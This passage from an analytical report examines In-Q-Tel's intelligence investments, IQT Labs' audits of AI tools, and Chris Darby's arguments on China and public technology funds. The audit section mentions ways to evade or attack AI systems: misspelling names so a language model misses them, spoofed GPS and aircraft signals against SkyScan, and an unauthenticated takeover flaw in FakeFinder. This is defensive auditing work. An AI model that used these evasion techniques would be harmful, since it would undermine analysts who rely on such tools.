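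A senior intelligence official thought Twitter was worried about the "optics" of seeming close to spies. Twitter told InformationWeek (*Twitter Blocks US Spy Agencies' Access To Dataminr*) that it had never authorised the sale of its data to a government for surveillance, which it called a longstanding policy. It would not tell the Journal how Dataminr had nevertheless served the agencies for two years.

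John Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, called it hypocritical to sell the data to private companies and deny it to the government. The Russian state broadcaster RT said it still had access. Wieczner (2016) reported in *CIA Director Is ‘Disappointed’ in Twitter and Dataminr* that the CIA's director, John Brennan, told a Senate hearing in June he was disappointed that American companies did not cooperate more within the law. But Jameel Jaffer, the ACLU's deputy legal director, wrote in a tweet quoted in Engadget's *Twitter blocks US spies from analyzing your tweets* (2016) that Twitter was "quite rightly" refusing to serve as an extension of the spy agencies.

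Inglis had a point, since the tweets were public and a hedge fund could buy the same alerts. Unlike a hedge fund, though, a government can put people on a watch list, which is a good reason to treat it differently. Twitter's ban covered both searches for everyone who tweeted about a protest and Dataminr's main product, alerts about events such as bombings, but that reason applies less well to the alerts.

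The dispute also revealed a weakness in the strategy Darby described. In-Q-Tel had backed an analytic engine, but Twitter controlled the data and could end the agencies' access regardless of what In-Q-Tel owned. In-Q-Tel remained an investor in Dataminr, according to Privacy International's *Twitter Bars Intelligence Agencies From Using Analytics Service*. The agencies lost access even though the pilot had evidently gone well; the official who complained about the decision had called the service "an extremely valuable tool".

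### Google, Project Maven and Darby's answer

At the 2020 hearing, subcommittee chairman Jim Himes asked how government could build a healthier partnership with technology companies. He mentioned Twitter's concerns about Dataminr and the Google employees who had objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. Google had decided in 2018 not to renew its Maven contract.

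Darby said the government and Silicon Valley did not speak the same language. A four-star general visited Silicon Valley in uniform with 50 people, he said, but a conversation in a cafeteria was what worked there. Bowsher could talk to founders about the government's interests because he saw them every day when they dropped their children off at school. Darby, who had been in his job for 14 years, had said earlier in the hearing that trust depended on continuity, which officials who changed jobs every two years could not offer. He also said that founders wanted to help their country and that In-Q-Tel had no trouble getting into early deals.

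In-Q-Tel's long list of investments supports Darby's point about founders, but Himes had asked about something else. Google's staff objected to Maven because they understood what it was for. Founders who accept money from a CIA-funded investor are already willing to work with spies, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what engineers at a large company think. DJ Patil, a former US chief data scientist who testified alongside Darby, came closer to the problem when he said technologists asked whether their work would support immigration enforcement or other policies they opposed. Better conversations might persuade some of them, but others would still refuse.

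### In-Q-Tel's own laboratories

In-Q-Tel also builds software itself. Lab41, its Silicon Valley laboratory, developed tools for finding connections in large datasets. In February 2016, Lab41 published an article on using the locations of a Twitter user's friends to predict where the user was. It was also testing whether neural networks could tell if a tweet was positive, negative or neutral about a given subject.

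The later IQT Labs built prototypes and tested them on unclassified problems that stood in for secret ones, according to In-Q-Tel slides (2023). In spring 2021 it began auditing AI tools. The intelligence community had published an AI ethics framework the year before, but Brennen pointed out in *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI* that the framework did not explain how to test a model for bias or how much bias was too much. IQT Labs set out to learn by doing audits, and published the results.

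#### FakeFinder

The first audit, from July to September 2021, examined FakeFinder, a tool that IQT Labs had built to detect deepfakes (videos altered by AI). A user uploads a clip, and six models from outside developers each predict whether it is fake. Five of the six were among the top performers in a competition run by Facebook.

In *AI Assurance*, Brennen and Ashley described three main problems. First, the auditors believed that every fake in the competition's training data was a face swap, in which one person's face replaces another's. FakeFinder might therefore miss other kinds of fake, and the tool didn't warn users of this. Second, a security flaw let anyone who could reach the system run commands on it without logging in, and potentially take it over.

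The third was bias. The auditors labelled a small set of videos by the apparent race and sex of the people in them, and a law firm, BNH.AI, tested two of the six models. It used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US discrimination law. For every five fakes a model caught among white faces, it should catch at least four among the faces of any other group. Both models fell short only for South Asian faces, which the auditors attributed to too few examples. The bigger problem was that the models called genuine videos fake. Brennen and Ashley reported that one model made this mistake with East Asian faces at 6.4 times the rate for white faces.

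The sample is too small for the exact multiple to mean much. But Facebook's researchers had found that the competition's winning models did worse on some groups, including people with darker skin. The error could lead an intelligence agency to dismiss real footage from China or North Korea as fake.

In-Q-Tel later turned the audit into a 90-minute exercise. *Finding Deepfakes* (Brennan, Sutherlin et al., 2025) describes a session at the National Defense University in September 2023. Students played officials who had relied on a fictional FakeFinder to judge a video during a crisis over Taiwan and were then told that the tool might be faulty. Under time pressure, the group used the intelligence anyway, and it turned out to be wrong.

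#### RoBERTa

RoBERTa is a language model that Facebook released in 2019. The auditors imagined an analyst using it to list all the people named in a pile of documents. To test this, they took 13 English-language novels, replaced the characters' names with names from other languages, and measured recall, the share of names the model found. Calix and Ben-Joseph, in *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models*, again used the four-fifths rule:

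recall for names from another language ÷ recall for English names ≥ 0.8

Names from widely spoken languages all passed, but names from Saisiyat, the language of a small community in Taiwan, failed. The auditors concluded that the model relied more on familiar fragments of names than on the surrounding sentence. Adding "son" to a name, as in "Sofíason", helped the model find it, while adding an unusual Saisiyat fragment made it harder to find. Someone who knew this could try to keep a name out of an analyst's list by spelling it oddly.

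The four-fifths rule is a lenient test for this job. A model that found 95% of English names and 77% of Arabic ones would pass, but an analyst using it to study the Middle East would miss nearly a quarter of the people named in the documents.

The auditors also had RoBERTa complete the sentence "[name] is carefully holding a ...", and used a second model to score how positive or negative the result sounded. Armenian, Azerbaijani, Korean and Arabic names produced negative scores on average. After the auditors added the Saisiyat fragment, names from almost every language produced negative average scores. This matters for tools like Geofeedia's that judge the tone of posts, because a model can rate a harmless sentence as more negative when it contains an unfamiliar name. IQT Labs (2022) also reported two security flaws in Jupyter, a program that data scientists often use to run such models.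 Jupyter's developers have since fixed both flaws.

A third audit covered SkyScan, an IQT Labs system that photographs aircraft and labels the pictures using the planes' radio signals. Ashley, Brennen and colleagues explained in *IQT Labs releases audit report of SkyScan* that the auditors devised ten attacks on the system, including fake GPS and aircraft signals.

In-Q-Tel deserves credit for publishing serious faults in its own tools. But FakeFinder was a prototype and RoBERTa was Facebook's, so the audits did not test any portfolio company's product. They do not show how well Primer summarises a document or how often Orbital Insight miscounts.

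### What secrecy hides

Outsiders know about many of the 2016 investments only because The Intercept obtained the brochure. In-Q-Tel declined an interview. Of the four social-media companies, only TransVoyant responded, and it confirmed the investment but could not discuss the scope of the relationship. Sherwood News could count only the AI companies that In-Q-Tel chooses to list, and the unlisted ones may well be those closest to secret work.

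Even when In-Q-Tel's backing of a company is public knowledge, the public usually cannot find out which agency tried the product, what changes In-Q-Tel paid for, or how often the software was wrong. It also cannot check whether an agency used a social-media tool on Americans. For example, anyone can confirm that In-Q-Tel backed Primer, but not whether a CIA analyst has ever relied on one of its summaries.

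## Darby's case on slow adoption, dual-use technology and China

Between 2019 and 2021, Darby argued publicly that the United States was taking its technological lead for granted while China followed a long-term plan. He discussed this with Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, in *In-Q-Tel President Chris Darby on Investment and Innovation in U.S. Intelligence* (2019), an episode of the Intelligence Matters podcast released on 23 April. CBS News' *In-Q-Tel President Chris Darby on the intelligence community's innovation challenges* summarises the interview. Darby went further at the House hearing of 12 February 2020, for which he also wrote a longer statement, *The Unseen Conflict* (2020). The fullest version is *The Innovation Wars*, an article he wrote with his In-Q-Tel colleague Sarah Sewall for the March/April 2021 issue of Foreign Affairs.

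Darby told the House subcommittee that he was speaking only for himself, not for In-Q-Tel, the government or the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. But in the December 2020 Eye on AI podcast *Biodata as an instrument of National Power*, he mostly explained the commission's recommendations, so the podcast is a less reliable guide to his own views.

### Why agencies are slow to adopt

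Darby blamed slow adoption largely on how agencies manage people. He thought two-year postings kept founders from trusting officials, and he criticised careers in which people who try something new have more to lose than to gain, quoting the old saying that nobody got fired for buying IBM. He told the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence that a technology company may have vice presidents aged 25, while government expects 25 or 30 years of service before a senior post. People also find it hard to leave government for industry and come back. Darby hoped that a shared national technology plan would give government and industry a common language.

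Darby wanted agencies to stop penalising people for sensible risks that went wrong, except where failure would be too dangerous, and to let people move "seamlessly" between government and industry. He had also suggested to a senior intelligence official that the Director of National Intelligence put up a big building in Silicon Valley.

Some of these remedies conflict. If two years is too short to build trust, making it easier to leave could shorten relationships further. Moving in and out would help only if people came back to the same subject and kept their contacts.

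Other witnesses supported parts of his account. DJ Patil, the former chief data scientist, said it took nearly five years to create the job title "data scientist" at the CIA, which until then had statisticians. *Innovation in the Intelligence Community*, a notice from the think tank CSIS for a talk by the subcommittee's chairman, Jim Himes, lists a "risk-averse culture" among the obstacles, along with secrecy and compartmentalisation. But better career rules would not shorten the security reviews and clearance delays that the 2001 panel and Nick Sinai described. Darby's emphasis on trust and continuity also suited In-Q-Tel, which offers agencies both.

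Asked how the agencies should change their culture, Darby first praised the "tremendous strides" they had made during his 14 years, citing their work with open sources and their move to commercial cloud computing. The agencies were his customers, so he had reason to be polite, but he had also seen these changes up close.

### How civilian technology became a security problem

Darby's argument about dual-use technology starts with phone networks, computing, power grids, healthcare and payment systems. This infrastructure is largely commercial, and he argued that a country that supplies it to others gains power without using force. He quoted Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, who told China's leader in 1994 that a nation without its own switching equipment was like one without an army.

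A country that buys a Chinese 5G network may find it easy to add Chinese mobile payments, then cameras with Chinese AI. Darby and Sewall called such exports "China's Trojan horse", because the buyer might also hand over its citizens' data.

They then asked who would pay for American alternatives. US government spending on research and development fell from 1.86% of GDP in 1964 to 0.83% in 1994. Companies spent more, but mostly on improving existing products, and much of the riskier work moved to startups. Venture capital firms fund those startups and need large returns within about ten years. A software company can often provide such returns because it is cheap to start and its subscriptions bring in money every year. A chip company needs far more money and may take decades to become profitable.

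In his written testimony, Darby called American venture capital "a pattern recognition business". Investors look for companies that resemble earlier successes, so they pass over university projects that are too early and hardware companies that have not yet sold anything. *The Innovation Wars* gives the example of Accel, an American firm whose investment in the Finnish maker of Angry Birds made a lot of money but did nothing for national security.

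American venture funding for semiconductors, for example, dried up as returns fell behind those in other sectors. Most US chip startups design chips but don't make them, so they had to go to TSMC in Taiwan or Samsung in South Korea for advanced manufacturing. Darby concluded that government should decide which technologies the country needs and invest where private investors will not.

Darby's case is weakest on which technologies to choose. His written testimony listed communications, microelectronics, high-performance and quantum computing, AI and biotechnology, which is too broad a list to help an official decide what to turn down. When Himes asked for the most urgent gaps, Darby narrowed it to microelectronics and biotechnology. He thought AI mattered mainly for its effect on neighbouring fields, and for AI itself he asked for more talent and better chips.

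### Two public investment funds

Darby and Sewall proposed a fund for young companies, with $100 million to $500 million a year, and another for companies ready to expand, with $1 billion to $5 billion. They offered In-Q-Tel as the model for the first fund, which would have received roughly one to five times In-Q-Tel's yearly public funding. For the second, they suggested an arm of the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests in projects abroad, or an independent not-for-profit. Private investors could invest alongside both funds.

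They preferred buying shares to giving grants, because with a grant taxpayers pay for the failures and get no direct share of a success. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Nine fail, and the tenth grows to be worth $5 billion. If the fund still owns 4% of it, the stake is worth $200 million, twice what the fund invested in all ten. If the same $100 million had been given as grants, the government would have got back only what the company paid in tax.

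But the argument for shares fits poorly with the argument for public money. Government is supposed to invest where returns are too low or too slow for private investors, and a portfolio of such companies is unlikely to produce many big successes. Darby and Sewall claimed only that the funds would probably recover some of their costs, and In-Q-Tel, their model, still depends on public money.

The sums were also too small for chip factories. The host of Eye on AI put the cost of one at up to $20 billion, or four years of the larger fund at its maximum. In February 2020 Darby urged the government to invest immediately in domestic manufacturing capacity. Speaking for the commission in December, he said it preferred a 40% tax credit to a publicly funded factory. The credit would be worth $8 billion if the whole cost of a $20 billion plant qualified. He did not want to move the whole supply chain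 to the United States, and was content to keep buying Dutch lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips.

### The 5G example

In early 2020 the US attorney general, William Barr, suggested buying stakes in Nokia and Ericsson, Huawei's European rivals. Darby told the subcommittee that the United States should "disrupt" Huawei instead. American companies already made handsets and the core of a phone network, but not the radio access network, the equipment that connects phones to that core. Parallel Wireless was trying to make this equipment more cheaply, and Darby said it was the only US company nominated for a 5G award at that year's Mobile World Congress, the industry's main trade show.

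Darby told the members that Parallel Wireless was an In-Q-Tel company, but he did not mention the investment in his written testimony, where he called the company "proof that the U.S. can compete." An award nomination is weak proof, since it does not show that phone companies will buy the equipment in bulk.

Sewall and Vickers (2020), who both worked for In-Q-Tel, explained the obstacle for startups in *The Real Security Innovation Gap*. The big suppliers sold complete phone networks whose parts did not work with other companies' equipment, so a startup with one good component could not enter the market. Common standards would let phone companies mix parts from different suppliers. But nobody knew how much demand there would be, and Sewall and Vickers doubted that private investors would move quickly enough.

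Darby thought Huawei was "definitely beatable", though probably not immediately, and wanted government help. He praised a Senate bill with $750 million for research into alternatives and $500 million to encourage the use of trusted equipment abroad. A year later, he and Sewall wrote that Washington had threatened to end intelligence cooperation with allies that bought from Huawei, but had no attractive alternative to offer them.

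### The objections to government as an investor

Himes told Darby that it was "culturally odd" for the United States to invest in some companies and subsidise others, and asked how to strengthen microelectronics without an industrial policy. Darby answered mainly by describing how In-Q-Tel works.

The practical objections are stronger. Private investors who avoid a field may be right to do so. Officials don't lose their own money when they are wrong, and they face pressure to favour well-connected companies and prop up failing ones. The US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to the solar-panel maker Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011. Officials who choose companies that already look strong may pay for work that would have happened anyway. Sewall and Vickers warned Congress not to fund what industry already planned to do.

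The Energy Department also lent Tesla $465 million in 2010 for a factory, and Tesla repaid it with interest three years later. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses this example in *America Is Losing the Innovation Race* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs. Tesla might not have survived without the loan, which suggests that private investors sometimes miss important companies. The loan also supports Darby and Sewall's preference for shares, since the interest was tiny compared with Tesla's later growth.

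According to Reif, China's local governments often support companies in favoured industries indiscriminately, which leads to overproduction and ruinous competition. He also said that the best fund managers dislike taking state money because it brings political interference. He still judged that China's huge investment had so far more than made up for these faults.

Darby and Sewall answered that an independent not-for-profit could hire experienced investors more easily than a federal agency. This addresses the lack of expertise better than it addresses favouritism, given what The Wall Street Journal found about In-Q-Tel's trustees. Darby and Sewall were also recommending their own employer's model, and In-Q-Tel's pilot and adoption rates are its own figures. On that evidence, the smaller fund was worth trying at the low end of their range, provided someone compared the companies it backed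 with those it rejected, but spending $5 billion a year was not justified.

### Did China overtake the United States in research?

Darby and Sewall wrote that China would overtake the United States in research and development spending by 2025 if trends continued. Whether it did so depends on how one converts yuan into dollars.

| Method of comparison | China's spending in 2024 as a share of US spending |
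|---|---|
| Latest estimate of what a yuan buys | 102% |
| The same method with 2020 price comparisons | about 90–95% |
| Market exchange rates | about 50% |

These figures come from the OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first two rows adjust for purchasing power, because a yuan spent on a researcher's salary in China buys more than it would abroad. On the latest estimate, 3.5 yuan buy as much in China as a dollar does in the United States. If the true number is four, China was still behind the United States. Statisticians designed these conversions for the whole economy, not for laboratories, which also buy equipment at world prices.

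*China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, puts China's spending at $1.03 trillion and America's at $1.01 trillion, using the measure most favourable to China. Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that China's statistics office put 2025 spending at 3.93 trillion yuan, 8.2% more than in 2024, but still called the country the world's second-largest investor in research. The forecast was therefore right about the direction and arguably about the date.

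The United States still led in basic research at universities and government laboratories. It spent $78 billion there in 2023, compared with China's $57 billion after adjusting for purchasing power. But Reif noted that China's spending had grown almost fourfold in ten years.

### Was labelled data a huge strength?

In 2019 Darby called data "the new oil" and predicted that, in AI, the world's largest labelled data set would be "a huge strength" for China, which had fewer privacy restrictions. Labelling a picture of a cow, for example, means telling a computer that it shows a cow.

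This view was reasonable at the time, because image-recognition systems learned from labelled examples and Chinese companies were strong in face recognition. But the language models that have since dominated AI learn mostly by predicting what comes next in unlabelled text. Although people also label or rate some of the data, a bigger store of labelled pictures does not help them much, and computing power matters more.

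TIME reported that control of AI chips and a larger share of top talent had allowed the United States to produce the most capable language models, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Chan testified to Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models named computing scale as the biggest disadvantage, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

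Rogelberg (2026), reporting on Stanford's annual AI Index, wrote that China had nearly closed the gap with the US. Futurism quoted the index's finding that the best US model led by 2.7% in March 2026 on Arena scores, which rank models by the answers people prefer. Data may have helped China get this close. ARI's *The Weakest Link* lists it as a Chinese strength, along with energy and talent. Data could also matter more outside chatbots. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, links China's open AI models to its strength in industry.

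Darby's warning about chips has held up better than his prediction about data. In 2020 he told the subcommittee that if the United States gave up microelectronics, it could lose everything built on them. Chips have since become the main American advantage in AI, though Taiwan still makes most of the advanced ones.

### What Washington did afterwards

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 gave Darby much of what he had asked for in microelectronics. It provided about $39 billion in incentives for chip factories and a 25% tax credit, less than the 40% the commission had wanted. TSMC, which Darby had said was counting on such incentives, now makes advanced chips in Arizona. The law did less for startups, his original concern. As Sewall and Vickers had pointed out, a factory in the United States does not necessarily give small companies access to its production lines.

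The act also relied on grants, the method Darby and Sewall had criticised. In August 2025 the Trump administration converted about $8.9 billion in awards promised to Intel, Darby's former employer, into a stake of roughly 10%, which let taxpayers share in any recovery. But Darby and Sewall had wanted independent funds to invest in startups according to published priorities. The government's direct purchase of shares in a large, struggling company was closer to Barr's idea for Nokia and Ericsson.

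Reif objected that direct state ownership makes a company's success depend on political connections, and that a government can go easy on companies it both owns and regulates. He proposed a public investment corporation whose board would serve fixed terms. It would buy shares in startups at their riskiest stages and offer them loans and loan guarantees. The corporation would resemble The Engine, a fund that MIT founded while he was the university's president, so he too was recommending a model he had helped create.

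Reif agreed with Darby that private investors neglect slow and expensive technologies, but called existing programmes, including In-Q-Tel, "piecemeal". His most useful addition is a proposal that the government promise to buy a set amount of a product once a company can make it. Darby and Sewall's funds would have given startups money but not a guaranteed customer, and In-Q-Tel's October 2026 agreement with the Pentagon doesn't guarantee purchases either.

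Reif was also concerned about politics. The Biden administration gave Sublime Systems, a low-carbon cement company, an $87 million grant in 2024, and the Trump administration cancelled it the next year. When the host of Eye on AI asked how to protect technology policy from politics, Darby defended the commission's plan for a White House council chaired by the vice president. He said things got done in Washington at the executive level, which may be true, but the next administration can undo them just as quickly.

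### Which AI dangers Darby discussed

When asked in 2020 what the worst outcome could be if the United States fell behind, Darby pointed to Ecuador, which had bought a Chinese surveillance system that he said used algorithms from the Chinese company SenseTime. He compared such exports to an "influence op". A government could justify the cameras as health monitoring during the coronavirus outbreak and keep them for other purposes.

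He also worried about dependence on Chinese technology. He said European countries were "all going to" WeChat and Alipay and that payments would soon pass through Shanghai. This was an exaggeration, since European shops mostly accepted the two apps for Chinese tourists. More broadly, he worried that a country that did not help build such systems would have no say in the norms for using them.

In the December podcast, Darby discussed AI and biology. He feared that BGI, a large Chinese gene-sequencing company, was collecting genetic data around the world that Chinese law could require it to share with the state. Engineered pathogens worried him "much more even than the nuclear threat".

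All these dangers come from people who use AI or control the systems it runs on. In his testimony, the December podcast and the article, Darby did not discuss AI that gives wrong answers or escapes human control. Patil raised reliability at the 2020 hearing and recommended checklists of what could go wrong with algorithms, as well as teams to look for ways to abuse them. In-Q-Tel began auditing AI tools soon after *The Innovation Wars* appeared.

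The commission's final report, published that March, also covered the subject, with a chapter on when people could justifiably trust AI systems. It called for more testing and for the intelligence agencies to be ready for AI by 2025. Darby was one of 15 commissioners and shared responsibility for those recommendations. In his own statements from those years, however, he worried that agencies would adopt AI too slowly, not that they might adopt a system that didn't work.
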